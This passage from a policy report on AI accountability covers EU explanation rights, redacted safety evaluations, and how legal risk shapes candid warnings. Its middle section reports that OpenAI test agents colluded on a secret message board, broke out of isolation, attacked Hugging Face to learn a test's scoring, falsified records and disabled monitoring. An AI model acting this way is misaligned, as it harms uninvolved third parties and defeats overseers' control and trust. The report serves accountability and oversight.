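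Article 86 is potentially more useful. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The request goes to whoever used the system, so a rejected job applicant asks the employer rather than the model's developer.

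Suppose an AI tool ranks a job applicant 214th out of 300 and the employer rejects her. A letter saying "AI supported our recruitment process" gives her nothing to dispute. She needs to know that the recruiter read only the top 40 applications, and that the tool marked her down for a two-year gap in her employment. If she spent those two years on a degree the tool failed to register, she can ask a human to look again. The European consumer group BEUC (2026) argues that people can't challenge such errors without knowing the reasons for a decision. A manual on the website of Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium, calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court.

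The employer may not know why the tool marked her down, and it can't rely on the tool's own explanation. It would do better to run her application again with the gap filled. If she rises from 214th to 30th, the gap was the reason for her low ranking. Like the hospital, the employer needs a record of which version of the tool it used.

It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. The EU did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, which shows the text before the July changes, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying recruitment tools as high-risk apply from December 2027, so an employer could argue that no such tool is legally high-risk until then. The duty to tell applicants about such a tool starts on the same day. Until then, the Act may give her a right to an explanation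 but no right to learn that a tool ranked her.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already provides a similar right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may add little to it in practice. The new right could make the most difference when a person approves the AI's recommendation, because the GDPR's rules mainly cover fully automated decisions.

Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can also complain to a national market surveillance authority, according to the law firm Steptoe. They may have trouble finding it, because the Future of Privacy Forum could identify only eight EU countries, out of 27, that had notified the Commission of a contact point by this summer, and three of those contact points were provisional.

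### The break-in at Hugging Face

These rights don't help people who have no dealings with a model or with anyone who uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated.

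The three researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but believed it would help the group cheat on the test.

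OpenAI first said publicly, on 21 July, that the agents were looking for test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters to other potential victims because keeping test answers off their servers won't protect them if agents may also break in to look for clues about the scoring.

The agents gained nothing from the attack because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI could have known before the test which tasks no model had solved, but not that agents would go this far to pass them.

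METR's inquiry is good evidence about why the agents attacked, but it had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, although METR says it mentioned every important redaction. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits, mostly to have AI agents read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. It says such agents are often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents under investigation had falsified, in what seemed to be small tests. The inquiry did not cover how far the security breach extended or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate, which are the questions a victim would ask first.

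### Which document could have warned the victim?

Hugging Face could not have learned about the danger from any of the usual safety documents.

| Document | Why it gave no warning |
|---|---|
| System card | Developers write these for releases, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved |
| Safety framework | It sets rules for the company and doesn't report what is going wrong in a particular test |
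| EU Model Report | It goes to the AI Office, and the Act excludes models that are still in testing |
| California's summary of internal-use risks | It goes only to the state and is confidential |

A system card for GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown that the model was good at hacking, but Hugging Face would still not have known that agents were escaping a test environment.

An incident notice could have warned Hugging Face, but the information first had to reach the right people inside OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and restarted the tests, and the break-in began on 11 July.

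An even earlier sign was specific to Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had probed the company's systems as early as 13 May. He thinks catching this at the time could have prevented the July attack. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of that attack, so a warning might not have revealed the weaknesses the agents later used. But it would have given Hugging Face almost two months to look for weaknesses.

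A useful notice could have been short: "Agents from one of our tests contacted your systems on 13 May. Here are the accounts they used and the times. We have stopped the test. Call this number if you see anything similar." Hugging Face would mainly need to know whether the agents could come back, so that it could decide whether to have staff on call over the weekend of 11 July. It would not need to know anything about the model's design or benchmark scores.

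After the attack, Hugging Face needed to know who was responsible. It had detected the break-in itself, but still didn't know which model was behind it when it published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security users. Companies that might become victims would benefit from having such access, and an emergency contact at each developer, before an attack.

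Hugging Face could then decide what to tell its own users, whom it had already advised to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised to notify the services' owners. The account holders depend on those owners to tell them. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, but account holders can't sue or even change their passwords in response if they never learn that an agent used their accounts.

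Private notices work only when the developer knows whom its agents have affected. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' involvement only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found it. Researchers have also linked the agents to activity on a dormant German wiki, where a notice might have gone unread. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, wants developers to release more data whenever their agents affect other people's systems. If that data included the times and network addresses of the activity, any website owner could search their own records for a match without waiting for the developer to identify the site as a victim.

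## What can be published and what is withheld

OpenAI could have sent Hugging Face the times and network addresses of its agents' activity without revealing anything valuable. Most safety evidence is harder to share. For example, the best proof that a filter has a weakness is the phrasing that gets past it, which is also what an attacker wants. Companies therefore publish their conclusions and withhold much of the supporting evidence.

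The reasons for this are often good, but each applies only to certain readers.

| What the company or tester withholds | Whom the reason keeps out | Who can still see it | When the reason runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that help attackers | Anyone the company can't vet | Risk committee, vetted auditors, regulators, other developers' safeguard teams | When every affected company has fixed the weakness |
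| Details that help competitors advance faster | Other developers, and so the public | Risk committee, board, auditors, regulators | When competitors have found the same method |
| Test questions | The public and any developer whose model will take the test | The auditors or regulators who run the test | When the testers retire the questions |
| Private data | Almost everyone, including most employees | The person concerned, and the few people who need the record | Rarely, though totals can be public at once |

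### Whom each reason keeps out

The risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold methods, but seldom a reason to withhold numbers. For example, hired testers got past the filter on the water-supply model in 6 of 400 attempts. An attacker would learn little from that figure except that persistence can work, but publishing the six successful phrasings would spare him from having to find them. Competitors are among those who should see the phrasings, since they may also work on competitors' chatbots.

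Competition is a reason to withhold different kinds of information. Anthropic's October announcement about evaluators gives information about computing power and training as examples of what it can't publish. Publishing this information would reveal it to competitors, but auditors can still have access if they keep it confidential. METR warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can give information away. Confidentiality also limits what auditors can say publicly. METR asks its staff not to make sweeping comparisons between companies based on what they learned in private, except in official communications.

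Secrecy between competitors also slows the spread of safety methods. Cotra points out that companies find it socially and legally hard to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. If a company leaves its monitoring methods out of those documents along with its training methods, its competitors have to work out monitoring for themselves.

Unlike most withheld evidence, test questions may need to be kept from the developer. If a company obtained an auditor's 3,000 questions about medicine doses, it could train its next model on them, and a perfect score would then mean very little. But the auditor could publish a random 300 of the questions and stop using them. If a tenth of all the questions were badly written, readers would find about 30 bad ones in the sample. The 2,700 unpublished questions would still work as a test.

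Privacy keeps evidence from more people than any other reason for withholding it, but companies can often publish totals instead. Anthropic published a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, from some 235,000 people, using a method meant to preserve their privacy. Totals are less safe for small groups, since a table covering only one patient reveals that patient's data. Privacy is also no reason to deny people their own records, including the patient whose penicillin allergy went missing from a summary.

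### METR's November assessment

METR's study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic is the hardest test of the competition argument so far. In eleven weeks of access, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

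Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if someone can state it clearly and grade the result. This excludes much of what researchers do, such as deciding what to try next.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

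| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores that include other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

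METR's chart includes the scores of unreleased models, so some of the private data is public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these scores rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. A sceptic could argue for that view if only the released models' scores were public.

Readers can check much less about the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the public version of the report omits the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. Readers also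 cannot check whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Outsiders can still use what is published. Cotra estimated how much faster each researcher would have to work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so she estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12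 times faster. The two figures are close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

### Taking METR's word

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR uses a table to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. So readers have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means, as well as its honesty.

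There are some grounds for doing so. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its finding did not simply confirm its expectations. METR has also criticized Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, which had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A careful reader who had only the February report would therefore have had good reason to doubt its conclusion, even though METR thought it was right.

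### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public and private versions of the August Risk Report gave noticeably different impressions on a closely related question. In public, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

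Both versions were accurate, but a reader of the public one could not tell whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97. The difference matters to anyone planning a response, because a factor growing by 10% a month would take about three months to rise from 1.5 to 2, but only about five days from 1.97.

None of the four reasons for secrecy explains this gap. The words "roughly two" would not help an attacker, help a competitor work faster, or reveal test questions or private data. Anthropic could fairly reply that it published its best guess and told the public it had become less confident about this risk. But a company has the most reason to describe a number carefully when the number is just below a threshold.

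Anthropic's framework has a threshold at 2. As Cotra describes the July version, a model crosses it when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

METR, which had seen the private version of the Risk Report, thought the models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks, based on METR's October figures, that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

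The threshold is public, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has crossed it, partly because the answer depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which lowers the average. If its fastest earlier pace was 20% above that average, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.67-fold increase by the framework's. To check whether the threshold has been crossed, an outsider would need the older internal figures and the redacted evidence about AI's share of the increase.

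### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic's argument for the redactions is partly about safety. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. But he defended the redactions, saying that the missing details have commercial value and that rival developers might use them to speed up their own research. If the missing pages explain how a company doubled its pace, publishing them could help other companies do the same. Someone who fears rapid progress should therefore want those pages kept from other developers, even if Anthropic's own motive is mostly profit.

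The company also points out that it gave METR deep access as a substitute for publication. Without that access, there might have been no study. That would have been a loss, because Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about AI and its risks come mostly from the companies themselves. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

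Cotra wants a higher standard, under which outside scientists have to trust only that an evaluator isn't lying and can judge the hard scientific questions themselves. She thinks METR came close in its report on the Hugging Face attack, where it described its methods but left out the prompts and code. METR's assessment of Anthropic falls well short. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, so the dispute is about how much to redact and who gets to see the redacted material.

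Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see all of it, and he endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The argument for a subpoena is strong because lawmakers have to decide whether to slow AI research down, and a company that would lose from slower research currently chooses what they see. But Congress is a political body, and some members might want to publish what they received. A subpoena would work better if it called for the redacted evidence to go to a few members and technical staff in a closed session.

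### A request from the House of Commons

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and requested a full copy. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

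Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted the case against publication but said it did not rule out confidential disclosure to a committee doing essential scrutiny. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right about the logic, because White's reason applies to competitors and a parliamentary committee is not one. To justify a refusal, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak. That worry is reasonable, because each extra reader adds risk. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 3% with three readers and 18% with twenty. The obvious compromise is to let two or three people read the report in a secure room without taking copies. The committee could also ask questions whose answers would be useless to a competitor, such as whether the hidden evidence suggests the estimate of 2 is too high or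 too low.

White also mentions in the letter that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A government could not enforce such a limit without measuring how fast the systems improve, and its inspectors would need much the same evidence that Anthropic is withholding from the committee. If Anthropic wants the law Amodei proposes, it will therefore eventually have to let some officials see that evidence.

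### Testing the remedies

Sharing full versions with a few trusted readers is the most promising remedy, and parts of it already exist. Anthropic sends its risk reports to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The EU's AI Office gets full Model Reports, and California gets confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But a confidential reader helps the public only by acting on what it reads or by correcting a misleading public version. One of these readers should therefore be assigned to compare the two versions of each report and certify, on the day the public version comes out, that both give the same answers to the main questions. METR did much of this for the August report, but its findings came out twelve weeks later.

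Counting and describing redactions takes little effort, and California already requires companies to describe theirs. METR's table at least shows where the argument is weakest for anyone outside the company. But a count alone can mislead. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, under terms that let the company redact anything or veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. By number of redactions, that review looks more open than the November assessment, although METR learned far more from the November assessment. Readers need to know which conclusions depend on the missing text, and METR's current terms allow it to tell them.

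Those terms could also give evaluators the right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and readers can't tell whether METR privately disagreed. Evaluators might not use a right to object, since METR admitted after its Frontier Risk Report that it had set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions to protect its relationships. It would be better to require a verdict on every important redaction, such as "justified", "unjustified" or "unable to judge", so that evaluators could object without having to start a dispute. They might often choose "unable to judge", because judging what would help a competitor requires knowing what competitors already know.

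Cryptography can prove some narrow facts without revealing the secret information. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct a long document from it. If Anthropic had published the hash of its private report on 14 August, the Commons committee could later check that the copy it received was the August text. An auditor could also publish the hash of its questions before a test and release the questions after retiring them, to prove that nobody had swapped hard questions for easy ones.

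Zero-knowledge proofs go further by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A company might use one to prove that a particular model got a particular score on a secret test. These proofs take a lot of computation for a large model, and they can't show that the test was good or that the company didn't run it many times. They also prove only the exact statement chosen. In August, for example, Anthropic could have proved that its central estimate was below 2, but the proof would have established nothing else about the estimate.

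## Candid documents and legal or commercial risk

Fear of a lawsuit can lead an engineer to leave a warning out of a document, or to word it so mildly that the people who approve a release don't notice it. This happens earlier than redaction, which can only remove a warning after somebody has written it down.

### How a warning becomes evidence

Someone who sues a company for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and an engineer's memo predicting it is some of the best proof available. If executives read the memo and went ahead anyway, a jury may add punitive damages.

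Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI agents will escape from a test environment and do $20 million of damage to other companies. A repair would cost $2 million. She could write "Agents may well escape, so we should not run this test", or "Isolation has some limitations that merit further review". The first might persuade the risk committee to pay for the repair, but the second almost certainly won't. Suppose also that the company must pay double if victims can prove it knew about the risk.

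| What she writes | What the committee does | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The blunt version | Pays for the repair | $2 million |
| The blunt version | Runs the test anyway | $12 million (0.3 × $40 million) |
| The mild version | Runs the test | $6 million (0.3 × $20 million) |

The blunt version costs the company the least if the committee acts on it and the most if it doesn't. The two versions cost the same on average when the committee has a 60% chance of acting (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6). An engineer who has watched the committee overrule several warnings will expect a lower chance than that, so she can soften her memo and honestly believe she is protecting the company. The committee then runs the test without learning that she estimated the risk at 30%.

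In a 2008 training presentation, which the US road safety regulator later made public, General Motors advised staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. An investigation that GM commissioned found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. GM didn't recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. The mild wording can't have helped senior managers see how serious the fault was, although the delay also happened because engineers misunderstood how the switch affected the airbags.

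Companies often get round the problem by putting the warning in a request for legal advice, which US courts generally can't make them hand over. The executives can then read a frank account. But the company may lose this protection if it shows the document to outsiders, so auditors and regulators probably won't see it.

### What California's complaint relies on

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two further reports that Bonta cites, both from this autumn.

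| OpenAI's words | How California uses them |
|---|---|
| Nearly a decade of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | OpenAI knew of the danger |
| Public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments | It misled the public |
| Internal policies | It broke its own rules |
| An admission to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The attack was not a one-off |
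| A statement by current and former staff about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | The need for controls is urgent |
| Reports that agents had disabled monitoring, and that more capable models are harder to supervise | The danger continues |

The warnings and assurances are most damaging to OpenAI when combined. A warning alone shows only that OpenAI knew of a danger, and a mistaken assurance might be an honest error. Together they support the claim that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous but told the public the tests were under control. OpenAI would therefore have gained more by making its assurances less confident than by softening its warnings.

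OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports. California's evidence includes reports of that kind, so an executive at another company might conclude that publishing them was a mistake.

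Withholding information has not worked well for OpenAI either. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, and California treats the gap as a sign of concealment. Bonta's office, which served a subpoena on 30 September, complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

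California wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance. The penalty for a false assurance could therefore grow with the number of people who read it, while very few people read an internal warning.

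A developer can't control the whole record by softening its own documents. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI, citing Hugging Face's interim technical report. Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 actions in the attack and, as the victim, had little reason to play them down.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that became public on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they were alleged to have shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, they denied mishandling anything.

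Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

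Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still reveal something he shouldn't. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the three shared and which rule it broke. The effect on their former colleagues, whom the letter describes as "afraid to speak", depends less on who is right than on whether they know what they may say. An employee who is unsure will say less than she is allowed to. If an evaluator asks her ten questions, she may answer only the four she is sure she is allowed to answer, and the evaluator may never find out that she knew more. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a list of what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first, which would also make it easier to enforce confidentiality where it is legitimate.

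David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time, though nobody has reported a link to the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts his essay for The Atlantic, in which he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing with the systems' abilities. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and thought rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

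A system card is not a natural place for its lead author to say that the company is moving too fast, and a lawyer would have good reason to cut such a statement. Financial reporting rules partly address this problem. When a listed US company changes its auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor, and the auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI company could adopt the same rule for when it replaces the person who leads its safety reports.

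### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on 26 October and went public in November. It had already covered many of the same dangers in its August Risk Report. The comparison below shows how each document treats the danger that a model does serious harm on its own initiative. The prospectus quotations come from Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

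| | Prospectus | August Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | A misaligned model causes a catastrophe |
| How likely it is | It "could" happen | "Low", up from "very low" in February |
| How well safeguards work | Models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures | "Likely" to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" if nobody has noticed it and it affects everything a model does |
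| Why it matters to the reader | More incidents, regulation and damage to the company's reputation and business | Whether the company should keep using and selling the models |

The Risk Report is the better guide to a decision, because the prospectus uses "could" for everything from losing key staff to endangering humanity. The prospectus is written this way because a company that goes public in the US is liable for a materially misleading statement or omission in it, even an innocent one. Adding a risk costs almost nothing and can spare the company a very expensive omission. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

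Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's long S-1 filing is candid about AI's risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

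The State of AI described a dilemma for the drafters of Anthropic's filing. If they wrote about the danger as Anthropic's own staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers could use the filing as a confession. If they used milder words, the filing would contradict the stated view of Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, who had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. That figure led Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* to draft a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilisation.

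A company's candid warnings about risk can be used against it in court. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to warn that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The same week, four nonprofits quoted the warning in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites a Google DeepMind research paper on severe harms from AI and states that "Defendants are not wrong."

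Going public also affects the documents that Anthropic writes for other readers. Rules against securities fraud can cover any public statement that misleads investors, including a system card or risk report. Shareholders also bring commercial pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts will complain that Anthropic is too slow if a competitor releases a stronger model. Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February under its own schedule. If Anthropic replaces phrases like "somewhat likely" with "could", the committee and the board will lose information along with the public.

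### The case for liability

Liability also gives companies reasons to test their models and to be honest about the results. A company can be negligent for failing to foresee what a careful one would have foreseen, so not having tested is a poor defence. A company also takes a legal risk if its prospectus describes an incident that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for presenting misuse of its users' data as only a risk when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it.

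Concealment is also expensive if discovered, so better investigators make frank memos more attractive. GM paid $900 million in 2015 to settle federal criminal charges that it had hidden the ignition fault. In the engineer's case, suppose there is a 50% chance that old messages or a former colleague will reveal what she really thought. The expected cost of the mild version then rises from $6 million to $9 million, and the blunt version becomes cheaper if the committee has even a 30% chance of acting on it.

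After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, as Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010. Claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline, but it clearly didn't cause a flood of lawsuits. A frontier developer has a harder task because it can't settle privately with everyone who might read its disclosures.

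The most damaging document for a company is a warning that it ignored. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of having "disregarded repeated warnings from experts both inside and outside the company" while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Softening the warnings would weaken such an accusation, but so would acting on them. The committee can make candour less risky by building a record of acting on candid warnings, which no law can do for it.

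### Protecting the person who warns

California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power over the problem, not reports to outside evaluators. Whatever the truth about Korbak's dismissal, a conversation with METR would not have been protected. Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports made to evaluators the company has let in, perhaps with rules for removing trade secrets.

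Protection from dismissal may not be enough to make people speak. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed about 17% of them. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41%. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed. California's law offers no financial reward. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties, but only for violations of securities law. An Anthropic employee could therefore receive a large reward for proving that the company misled investors about a safeguard, but not for proving only that the safeguard didn't work.

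### False statements and safe harbours

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The exception is a sensible way to treat honest mistakes, but the rule still encourages companies to be vague, because a specific number is easier to prove false than a phrase like "acceptable risk".

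In February the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). A precise promise would have been easier to enforce, so the company's lawyers have little reason to want one. A penalty for false statements therefore works best when the law also requires specific statements, such as a failure rate with the number of tests behind it.

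If victims could never use the engineer's memo in court, ignoring it would cost the company $6 million instead of $12 million. The engineer could then write frankly without putting the company at risk, but the committee would have less reason to listen. A better rule would be a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability with conditions attached. The memo would be protected only if the company made the repair, or recorded a serious reason for not making it, within a fixed time. US courts already apply part of this idea by generally not letting victims use a repair made after an accident as proof of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. But many courts admit the internal investigation that explains why the repair was necessary.

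### Reporting near misses as pilots do

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain because of the same confusion over their instructions. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

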